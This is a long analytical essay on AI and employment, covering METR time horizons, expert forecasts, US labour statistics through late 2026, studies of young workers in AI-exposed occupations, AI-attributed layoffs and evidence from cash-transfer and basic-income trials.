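American households in the top fifth by income spend about 4.3 times as much in total as those in the bottom fifth, but the gap is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas also cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than three-quarters of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in prices. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid 44% more for human-made art prints when only one copy existed, and 21% more for AI-generated prints.

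The experiment suggests that people care less about owning a unique work if AI made it, but it doesn't show that they would pay ten times as much for a human nurse.

Korinek and Juelfs call such work "nostalgic jobs" and think it could keep wages above subsistence only if customers could tell humans from machines and still preferred humans when machines did the job better. Restrepo doubts that they would prefer humans in medicine, and asks whether parents would refuse a sick child better treatment because it lacked "the human touch".

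Customers would also need enough money to pay for human services. Someone who has lost a job cannot afford a therapist, so the therapist may lose work as well. If most income went to a few owners of capital, the number of human-service jobs would depend largely on which services those owners wanted. A basic income might help preserve these jobs by giving more people money to spend on such services.

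Imas estimates that these services already employ nearly 50 million Americans, or about 30% of workers. They would have to employ more than three times as many people to take in all other workers. Imas argues only that human work will remain a substantial part of rich economies, even if the labour share falls, not that these services will employ everyone. Poorer countries that depend on exporting ordinary goods may do worse.

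Phil Trammell replied to Imas that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. He added that people today are hundreds of times richer than people were then, but spend almost nothing on human performers, presumably because inventors have given them so many other things to buy. AI would speed up the invention of new products, so what today's billionaires buy may be a poor guide to what everyone will want when they are richer.

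Teaching and health care support Imas's argument better than performing does, because they employ many people. But both fields grew while no machine could replace a teacher or a nurse, so it is hard to know how much of the growth came from a preference for humans rather than from the lack of an alternative.

### Why capable AI does not replace workers at once

By one widely used measure, AI models are becoming more capable very quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, mostly on software tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles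 about every 3.6 months, and at that rate models would complete half of month-long tasks by about August 2027.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their absolute length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human task times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn a 27-hour horizon into one of about 12 or 62 hours.

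An AI with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily replace someone who works on 27-hour projects. Suppose the AI fails half the time, and a person takes three hours to check its work and has to redo the whole task when it fails. On average, the person spends 16.5 hours per task instead of 27. That is a large saving, almost 40% of the labour, but the person still does most of the work.

Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than humans at grading philosophical arguments. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who treat the time horizons as a forecast that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers.

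Employees also learn on the job, such as by remembering last month's mistakes and finding out which clients need careful handling. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that models' weakness at this kind of learning limits their productivity, and that it is naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work. This helps explain why capable models have not yet replaced most workers, but it is not a prediction that they never will, since Patel still expects superintelligence by 2030.

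Firms need time to reorganise as well. The talk *What will be left for us to work on?* describes this as the slowest stage in the spread of a technology, one that takes decades and has barely begun even in software engineering. Tyler Cowen thinks one person with AI agents may already be able to do the work of a think tank, but calls it "very, very, very wrong" to expect society to rebuild its institutions in a year or two.

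Slow adoption would give workers time to retire or retrain and governments time to prepare. This extra time would not help in the long run if machines could also do the jobs people retrained for. New companies may also adopt AI faster than old ones, because they can organise themselves around it from the start.

### What forecasters expect

The most detailed survey of expert opinion is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public about the American economy. They described three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. With moderate progress, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days. With rapid progress, it surpasses humans at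 most mental and physical tasks.

On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The table shows the median forecasts for the participation rate, which was 62.6% in January 2025.

| Group | 2030, all things considered | 2050, all things considered | 2030, with rapid progress | 2050, with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 58.3% | 59.1% | 55.0% |
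| AI experts | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Expert forecasters | 62.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 54.6% |
| General public | 62.0% | 60.0% | 60.6% | 57.7% |

An ageing population would lower labour force participation even without AI. To estimate AI's effect, Karger and colleagues therefore compared the economists' 2050 participation forecasts for rapid AI progress (55.0%) and slow progress (59.2%). The difference is 4.2 percentage points, or 11 million of about 270 million adults, which they round to 10 million lost jobs.

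This would be a very large change, but most adults would still be working. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, reports a forecast of 6% unemployment if AI progress is rapid. With 55% participation, about 52% of people aged 16 and over would have a job, down from about 60% in early 2025. Some of the others might have stopped working because they were richer, so even the 10 million may overstate how many would want a job and not find one.

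The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges for 2050 and found about a 14% chance that participation would be below 45% if progress was rapid. A fall that large would take more than 45 million people out of the labour force. The economists also gave rapid progress itself a 14% chance, so their forecasts imply roughly a 2% chance of both. Though low, that may be high enough to justify some preparation.

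The survey may also have underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the slow scenario for 2030, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. METR's results suggest that models had roughly reached this level by November 2026, although freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks. The scenarios also cover robots, which may be progressing more slowly.

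Whether jobs become scarce also depends on how the economy responds to AI, so better forecasts of AI progress would not settle the question. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Tawil divides the debate into how soon AI will do many tasks reliably and how strongly the economy will create new jobs. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed about the long run mostly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy. They disagreed less about whether such AI would arrive. The economists who expected little disruption often pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity.

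Forecasts of when machines will be able to do all human work vary even more, partly because they depend on how the question is asked. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers published in 2024, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, but the median date for machines being able to do every occupation was 2116. The two questions should have similar answers, so I would not put much weight on either date.

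Some people who follow AI closely expect full automation much sooner. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil's median date is 2040. Erdil sees about a 20% chance that AI will improve so rapidly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other researcher in the debate, puts that chance above 50%.

Full automation in 2040 would meet Korinek and Juelfs's condition that machines can replace people in every kind of work, but might not meet their condition that the machines cost less than a person needs to survive. If the most expensive replacement cost $1 million a year in 2040 and the cost halved every year, it would fall to about $1,000 by 2050. Even assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected more than half of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050.

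## What employment figures show so far

In late 2026 the United States did not have a general shortage of jobs. About 4% of the labour force was unemployed, which is low by historical standards. But firms were hiring less than in 2022, more people had been out of work for over six months, and fewer people in their early twenties had jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

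The table compares the main indicators with their levels around November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Indicator | Late 2022 | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 3.5–3.7% | 4.0% (November 2026) |
| Participation rate | 62.1% | 61.8% (November 2026) |
| Share of adults with a job | 59.9% | 59.3% (November 2026) |
| Share of the unemployed out of work for 27 weeks or more | 20.6% | 27.6% (October 2026) |
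| Job vacancies | Over 10 million | About 7 million (end of 2025) |
| Hourly pay, change over 12 months | About +5% | +3.0% (November 2026) |
| Employee pay and benefits, share of gross domestic income | About 52% | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Employment of 22–25-year-olds in exposed occupations | Starting point | 11% lower (June 2026) |

### Unemployment and participation

The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys about 60,000 households a month. It counts people as unemployed if they had no work in the survey week, were available for work and had looked for it in the previous four weeks (*The Employment Situation*, 2026). Unemployment fell to 3.4% in April 2023, then rose to 4.6% in November 2025, according to Haver Analytics. A year later it was down to 4.0% (Money Tracker Daily, *Jobs Report*, 2026), although AI models had become far more capable in the meantime.

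The fall in unemployment is less encouraging than it looks. In November 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put labor force participation (the share of adults working or looking for work) at 62.5% and the share of adults with a job at 59.6%. Both were lower a year later. If participation had stayed at 62.5% and no more people had been in work than actually were, unemployment in November 2026 would have been 5.1%.

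Part of the drop in participation may be a statistical artefact, because the Bureau updates its population estimates each January without revising earlier months to match. Participation has changed little since January 2026. Population ageing also lowers participation. Among people aged 25 to 54, participation was close to 84% at the end of 2025, more than a percentage point higher than in late 2022.

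Monthly job counts are easy to overinterpret. *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (PBS News, 2026) reports that loss for November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change as statistically significant only if it is at least about 122,000, so a loss of 6,000 is indistinguishable from no change.

Analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from the November jobs report. The economist Carl Weinberg called it "awesomely strong", arguing that most people who want work already have it and firms cannot find more workers (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). But firms short of workers usually raise pay, and average hourly pay had risen by only 3.0% in a year when prices rose by 3.7%.

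The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have too little work, because anyone who did any paid work in the survey week counts as employed. In October 2026, 4.8 million people worked part-time because they could not get full-time hours, compared with 3.7 million in Pacific Coast Business Times' figures for late 2022.

Another 6.0 million people wanted a job but were not looking for one or could not start one. Adding them to the 7.1 million unemployed gives 13.1 million, or 7.4% of everyone who had or wanted a job. That is almost double the official unemployment rate, but more than nine in ten people who wanted a job had one.

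If AI were eliminating office work on a large scale, unemployment among graduates would probably be high. In October it was only 2.6% for graduates aged 25 and over. Professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting, had added 269,000 jobs in a year. However, the graduate figure excludes those under 25, who may be the most affected.

### How hard it is to find another job

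The number of people unemployed for at least 27 weeks rose from 1.2 million in November 2022 to almost 2 million in October 2026. This increase accounts for about 70% of the total rise in unemployment over that period. Many of these people will have used up their unemployment insurance.

The long-term share of unemployment can mislead, because it rises when layoffs fall and fewer people are newly unemployed, even if nobody has more trouble finding work. In this case the number of long-term unemployed also rose, which is a worse sign. That is not evidence about AI in particular, since people struggle to find work whenever firms hire less, whatever the reason.

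Job vacancies in the United States fell from a peak of about 12 million in March 2022 to about 7 million at the end of 2025, or from two per unemployed person to slightly under one. The peak was abnormal because firms were all hiring at once after the pandemic. In 2019 there were also about 7 million vacancies, but fewer unemployed people to fill them.

Vacancy counts can overstate how many jobs people can get. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs they have little intention of filling. Vacancy counts also include jobs that pay too little to live on.

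Hiring and departures from jobs have both fallen since 2022, a combination economists call "low hire, low fire". Unemployed people have trouble finding work even though those with jobs are fairly secure. This explains how long-term unemployment could rise while the overall unemployment rate stayed low.

### Pay and the labour share

Average hourly pay reached $38.10 in November 2026. It had risen by about 16% in four years, while prices had risen by about 13%, so an hour's pay bought slightly more than in late 2022. However, it bought less than it had a year earlier.

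Average pay can rise because low-paid people lose their jobs. If three people earn $15, $25 and $50 an hour, their average pay is $30. If the person earning $15 is laid off, the average rises to $37.50, although nobody has had a raise. Something like this happened in April 2020, when restaurants and shops closed and average pay jumped.

Labour's share of income has fallen more clearly. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The share was about 58% in 1970, so most of the decline came before modern AI. Each percentage point is now worth over $300 billion a year, or roughly $2,000 per worker.

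Workers' share of gross domestic income can fall even when workers lose nothing, because gross domestic income includes the money firms need to replace worn-out equipment, which is not profit. Suppose an economy's income is 100, of which workers get 50 and replacing equipment takes 15. If firms buy AI chips that wear out quickly, and replacing equipment takes 17, total income rises to 102 and the workers' share falls to 49%, though neither workers nor owners are better or worse off. The workers' share also leaves out most of what self-employed people earn, so it falls when employees become freelancers.

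Even a real fall in the labour share does not mean jobs are scarce, because chipmakers can earn enormous profits without anyone losing a job. A falling labour share with low unemployment looks more like Dynan and colleagues' scenario of unequal growth than their scenario of permanent displacement.

### Britain and the euro area

If AI were already causing general unemployment, the unemployment rate should be rising in most rich countries, because they all have access to much the same models. British unemployment rose from just under 4% in late 2022 to just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to the Office for National Statistics. But in April 2025 the British government raised both the minimum wage and the payroll tax on employers, which made hiring more expensive, especially for young people in their first jobs.

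In the euro area, unemployment fell from about 6.7% to just over 6% during the same three years. Differences in national policy and growth therefore seem to have mattered more than AI.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month, at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings that the model GPT-4 gave to each occupation's tasks.

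Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4%.

Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment has fallen by about 11% since 2022 in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore say that young employment in the exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). The gap was 15% in July 2025.

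Older workers show no comparable gap. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the results monthly, shows the contrast within single occupations. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen a great deal, while that of developers over about 35 has grown. The pattern is similar in customer service. Employment of home health aides, whose work AI can barely do, has grown fastest in the youngest group.

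Firms seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Departures fell at least as much in jobs exposed to AI as in other jobs, but hiring in exposed jobs fell behind after 2022. Base pay grew at similar rates in both groups, though the data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid occupations.

Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether users hand over a task or work on it with the model. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand over tasks, but not where they mostly collaborate. For workers in their forties, employment grew slightly faster in occupations with more collaboration. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is some of the best evidence that AI is partly responsible for the fall in young workers' employment.

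One possible reason is that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks and worse at what they learn from experience. A law firm with AI may therefore have less use for a new lawyer and more for a partner.

### Other explanations for the gap

Three things other than AI could each have reduced the hiring of young office workers. American interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Technology firms had hired unusually many people during the pandemic, and remote work may have made it harder to train beginners.

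To test such explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for other differences between them. The table shows how far employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed group fell behind employment in the least exposed group, at firms the researchers could follow since 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth |
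|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Accounting for sensitivity to interest rates makes almost no difference to the result. But the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms. Leaving out computer occupations or technology firms also changes little, which counts against earlier overhiring in technology as the main cause.

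Education is a more serious problem, because adjusting for it halves the gap. With all three adjustments, the gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Graduates may have fared worse for reasons other than AI, such as poorer teaching during the pandemic. But AI may be best at the work graduates do, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The data cannot separate the two possibilities.

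Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to others early in the pandemic, by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall returned them to their old position by November 2022. The other 17 came afterwards, when a simple return to normal should already have ended.

The timing does not fit AI perfectly either. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024 under the broadest set of adjustments in its February 2026 update, and earlier declines probably had other causes. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, cites findings of similar declines in young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. ChatGPT was released on November 30 that year, so it can hardly explain a decline already under way.

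ADP's sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations compared with the whole economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the margin of error included zero. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

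A 2026 study by Tucker at the Census Bureau is a useful check because it uses government records rather than data on one company's clients. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Tucker found a similar divergence by age in exposed industries, fewer people entering junior jobs, and a limited role for interest rates. Tucker also found that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. Comparing industries is imprecise, since an insurance company employs cleaners as well as claims clerks.

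### Why other studies find little or no effect

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, has repeatedly looked for signs that AI is affecting the labour market as a whole by measuring how much the mix of occupations has changed. If a town goes from 50 clerks and 50 cooks to 45 clerks and 55 cooks, the mix has changed by 5%, because five of the 100 workers would have to switch jobs to restore it.

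The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations in the United States was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before AI was widely used. Occupations more exposed to AI had not lost more jobs than others. An update with data through March 2026 still found no statistically significant fall in employment in the most exposed sectors, according to Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It*.

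These results conflict less with the ADP study than they seem to. In the ADP sample, people aged 22 to 25 held roughly 6% of the jobs in the two most exposed groups in 2022. If their employment in those groups had grown as fast as it did for people their age in the other groups, total employment there would be only about 1.3% higher. A measure of the whole occupational mix could easily miss a difference that small, and it would not detect older workers replacing young ones within an occupation.

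For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI about their use of chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their time on average. But neither pay nor hours changed noticeably, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

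Comparing AI users with non-users avoids the problem that occupations exposed to AI may be doing badly for other reasons, but it can miss some of AI's effects. A survey of workers leaves out graduates whom no firm hires, and a firm that expects AI to improve may stop hiring before it adopts any. If firms with AI take customers from firms without it, the comparison could also hide effects on workers at both.

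The Danish study also ended in 2024, when people mainly used chatbots to draft text and answer questions. It is good evidence that those tools had little effect on pay or employment in their first two years, but much weaker evidence about the AI agents of 2026, which can carry out long tasks on their own.

All of these studies depend on how researchers define exposure. A rating based on GPT-4 reflects what people thought language models could do in 2023. Exposure covers tasks that AI helps with as well as those it takes over, so an occupation can be highly exposed and still grow. If AI now affects jobs rated as unexposed, comparing the two groups will understate its effect. Each fifth contains the same number of occupations, but the most exposed fifth has 38% of the jobs in the ADP sample and the least exposed has 6%.

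Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* finds the evidence inconclusive and calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems too dismissive of the finding on young workers, which has persisted through another year of data and also appears in government records. But it is a fair warning against attributing the whole 19% to AI.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. In May 2026 employers announced 97,006 cuts and attributed 38,579 of them, or 40%, to AI. Announced cuts fell by more than half in June and stayed low until November, when they rose to 75,321 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

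Employers attributed 20,992 of the November job cuts to AI, over 16 times as many as in October, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网 (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍*, 2026).

| Period in 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 (40%) |
| October | 43,994 | About 1,300 (3%) |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 (28%) |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 (21%) |

The swings in announced job cuts in October and November did not reflect changes in AI's capabilities. A few large announcements can dominate a month's total. In November, Ohio-based Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Makers of consumer products announced 16,807 cuts that month, and Ohio had 15,790, compared with 1,380 a year earlier. One company's plan for the next four years may therefore account for much of that month's total.

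Companies also choose which reason to give for job cuts. A chief executive may blame AI because it sounds forward-looking, whereas admitting to falling sales could alarm investors. A firm may also cut staff to pay for AI, or because it expects AI to do their work later. In both cases AI contributed to the decision but has not yet replaced anyone. Particle.news reports that the analyst Franco Scapin thinks companies are using automation as a catch-all explanation.

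American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so 142,393 announced cuts in 11 months are under 1% of the total. Announced cuts overall were also 41% lower than in the same months of 2025, though much of that drop came from government, which had made huge cuts the year before. Excluding government, they fell about 23%.

The announcements still have some value as evidence. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said the companies citing AI in November included insurers and consumer goods makers as well as technology firms (Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026)). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record. Layoff counts can overstate the effect of AI, but they can also understate it, because they don't include a company that hires 50 fewer graduates.

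### Call centres

Call centres are a good place to look for early job losses, because chatbots can already handle many routine calls. Revelio Labs, a company that tracks workforces, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. Chatbots may have contributed, but companies also move call centres between countries and replace phone lines with websites.

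In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who left their jobs found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. This looks more like a slow change of occupations than a lasting shortage of jobs. But AI may be able to do much of that work too, so some of these workers could be displaced again.

### Whether jobs are scarce now

If the whole U.S. economy resembled the ADP sample and AI caused the entire gap, then by a rough calculation about 1.4 million more people aged 22 to 25 would have had jobs in exposed occupations by mid-2026 without AI. If the gap were a sixth as large, as estimated from the American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024, the number would be a little over 200,000. Fewer than that are unemployed, because some of these people found other work.

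Even a loss of 1.4 million jobs is less than 1% of American employment, and about a seventh of the 10 million jobs lost in Dynan and colleagues' permanent displacement scenario. Nothing in the figures for unemployment, participation or pay suggests a larger loss that the studies have missed. Slow hiring hurts people looking for work, but high interest rates, an uncertain economy and the end of the post-pandemic boom could all have contributed to it.

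Some people are nevertheless having a harder time than the national figures suggest. A 23-year-old who trained as a programmer may find few programming jobs, even while hospitals and home care agencies are hiring. Whether this counts as a shortage of jobs depends partly on whether the available work pays enough to live on and whether it lasts.

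## What cash payments do to work, and what the experiments cannot show

If people work less when they receive unconditional cash, starting a basic income early reduces the country's output. If a town has 100 jobs and 100 workers, and a payment leads four workers to quit, four jobs stay empty. But if 150 people want the 100 jobs and the payment leads six to stop looking, all the jobs still get filled and the other 144 people face slightly less competition. The loss from starting early therefore shrinks as jobs become scarce, at least where one worker can easily replace another. How large it is today depends on how many people would stop working.

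### The OpenResearch trial

The best American evidence comes from a trial that Sam Altman helped fund, reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026). The trial followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, most of them in or near Dallas and Chicago. Two nonprofits gave 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023. The other 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants' household income averaged about $29,900 before the trial, so the larger payment raised it by 40%.

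People who received $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, which averaged 30.3 hours, counting people without jobs as zero. Recipients' partners cut their hours by roughly the same amount. Excluding the payments, recipients' own income was about $1,800 a year lower, or 5%. For each extra dollar paid, a recipient's other income fell by 16 cents and the household's by 28 cents.

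An average fall of 1.3 hours a week could come from everyone working slightly less or from a few people not working at all. Employed people in the comparison group worked about 41 hours a week, so the average would fall by the same amount if three people in 100 gave up a job and the rest worked as before. Vivalt and colleagues find that most of the change came from people being out of work. Their preferred estimate is that the payment lowered the share with a job by 4.1 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points using surveys alone and 6.6 using state payroll records alone. The payroll records miss a lot of gig and contract work, but the researchers found no sign that recipients had moved into it.

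Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. Their spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's average of 7.8 months, but the jobs they took were no better, although supporters of basic income often hope that people who can afford to wait will find better ones. The researchers asked about pay, benefits, training, schedules and treatment by managers, and could rule out an average rise in pay of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but hardly any more of them started one. People in their twenties reduced their work more than people in their thirties, and some of them may have been studying, though the trial found no clear increase in degrees.

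Mureithi reads these results as a challenge to the claim that unconditional payments inevitably make people unwilling to work. That is fair, since the great majority of people who would have worked still did. But the payment did reduce work, and nothing else recipients did made up for the lost production. How much this matters depends on who bears the loss. Someone who gives up $1,800 of earnings for more free time presumably prefers the time. Other people lose the taxes on those earnings, which Vivalt and colleagues put at only about four cents per dollar paid out, because the participants had low incomes and paid little tax.

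The United States has roughly 200 million people aged 18 to 64. If all of them responded as the participants did, about 8 million fewer would have jobs, which is close to the 10 million displaced workers in Dynan and colleagues' harshest scenario. But this estimate holds only if surgeons and 60-year-old teachers would respond like young, low-income adults, and if a national payment would work like a gift to 1,000 people.

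### Trials in other countries, and Alaska's dividend

The table compares the OpenResearch trial with other well-known tests of regular cash payments. They differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

| Place and dates | Payment | Who received it | Comparison | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois, 2020–23 | $1,000 a month for three years | 1,000 low-income adults aged 21–40 | 2,000 similar people on $50 a month | Employment down 4.1 points, hours down about 1.3 a week |
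| Finland, 2017–18 | €560 a month for two years | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25–58 | About 173,000 others on unemployment benefits | No clear change in the first year, about six more days of work in the second |
| Germany, 2021–24 | €1,200 a month for three years | 122 people aged 21–40 who lived alone | About 1,580 similar people | None found; both groups worked about 40 hours a week |
| Kenya, from 2018 | About $22 a month for 12 years | Every adult in 44 villages | 100 villages without payments | No fall in total work after about two years, but a move from wage work to self-employment |
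| Alaska, since 1982 | Usually $1,000–2,000 a year since 1996, with no end date | Nearly all residents, including children | A weighted average of other states | No change in employment, part-time work up 1.8 points |
| United States, 1968–82 | A negative income tax, mostly for three to five years | Low-income families in four experiments | Similar families without it | Husbands worked about two weeks a year less, wives and single mothers about three |

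Finland's trial could not show whether a basic income leads people to quit their jobs, because everyone in it started out unemployed. It paid people about as much as their usual benefit, removed the obligation to look for work, and let them keep the money if they found a job. This increased the financial gain from working, so the lack of a clear effect on employment in the first year is rather surprising. The second year is hard to interpret because the government tightened the rules for people on ordinary benefits in January 2018, which may have changed how the comparison group behaved.

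The German trial, reported in 2025, attracted attention because recipients went on working full-time. But if its payment had reduced employment by as much as the payment in the American OpenResearch trial did, only five of the 122 recipients would have stopped working, and a trial of that size could easily fail to detect a change that small. The German trial also enrolled only people who lived alone, so it excluded partners, who accounted for about half of the fall in hours in the OpenResearch trial.

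In Kenya, people used the money to start small businesses, which suggests that a lack of cash had been holding them back. A payment of $22 a month can buy stock for a village shop. A payment of $1,000 a month seems less likely to help many people start businesses in Chicago, where opening a shop costs far more, and the OpenResearch trial found no such effect.

The American experiments of 1968 to 1982 found larger reductions in work, but they tested a negative income tax. Participants had two reasons to work less, because they had more money and kept less of each extra dollar they earned. Some of the apparent fall in work was underreporting, since participants could get a larger payment by leaving out some of their earnings. Economists have used these experiments and studies of lottery winners to isolate the effect of having more money. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent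 Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) gives the usual finding that a 10% rise in unearned income reduces earnings by about 1%.

Alaska's dividend offers the best chance to see what happens when everyone gets a cash payment. Because nearly all Alaskans receive it, Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with an average of other states that had closely matched it before the dividend began in 1982. Afterward, the share of Alaskans with a job was 0.1 percentage points higher than in the combined states, which is practically no difference. Part-time work rose, which could mean that full-time workers cut their hours or that people who had not been working took part-time jobs.

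Jones and Marinescu think the dividend had two effects on employment that roughly cancelled out. Evidence from lottery winners suggests that it should have reduced the share of people with jobs by 1.7 percentage points. But Alaskans spend the money in local shops and restaurants, which then need more staff, and earlier research on local spending suggests that this should have added 1.0 point. Some indirect evidence supports this explanation. Employment seems to have fallen in industries that sell mainly outside the state, which gain little from local spending, and held steady in those that serve local customers.

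The other explanation is that the dividend is too small to make anyone quit. An Alaskan gets about as much in a year as the OpenResearch recipients got in one or two months. The average family receives around $3,900, which won't pay the rent for long. In a 2017 survey, 55% of Alaskans said the dividend had no effect on people's willingness to work, 21% thought it had a positive effect and 16% a negative one. The Alaskan evidence is therefore reassuring about a small early payment, like the one Korinek and Juelfs suggest, but is a much weaker guide to the effects of $12,000 a year.

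### Why many pilots report more work

American cities and charities have run many smaller pilots. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted at least 122 between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to over 40,000 people. Thirty were randomised trials with published employment results, and on average they found that cash raised the share of people with jobs by 0.8 percentage points.

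That average does not necessarily contradict the OpenResearch trial, because averaging can give a trial with 50 recipients as much weight as one with 1,000. Stockton in California, for example, paid $500 a month to 125 households, and researchers reported more full-time work after a year. In a group that small, each household accounts for 0.8 percentage points. The payments also tended to be smaller than OpenResearch's or to last less time. Of the other American programmes that Vivalt and colleagues review, one paid new mothers $333 a month and another paid people in Chelsea, Massachusetts, up to $400 a month for less than a year. Researchers found no significant change in employment in either programme.

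Some favourable reports rest on weaker evidence. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) concludes from over 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment, but its evidence includes participants' own accounts and studies that did not assign the cash at random. Looking only at recipients can be misleading, as the OpenResearch figures show. The share of recipients with a job rose from 58% before the larger payments began to about 72% during the trial. An evaluation without a comparison group could have credited the cash with this 14-point rise, but the share also rose in the comparison group, from 59% to 74%. Many participants had enrolled during the pandemic, and jobs became easier to find afterwards.

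These pilots rarely enrol the people whom AI might displace. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) describes programmes in the San Francisco Bay Area, with funding from Google, that paid roughly $1,300 a month for a year. One recipient in Santa Cruz, a community college student with a toddler, used the money to take in her mother and sister after her grandfather died. Stories like this illustrate how much cash can help a family in trouble, but they do not measure its effect on employment.

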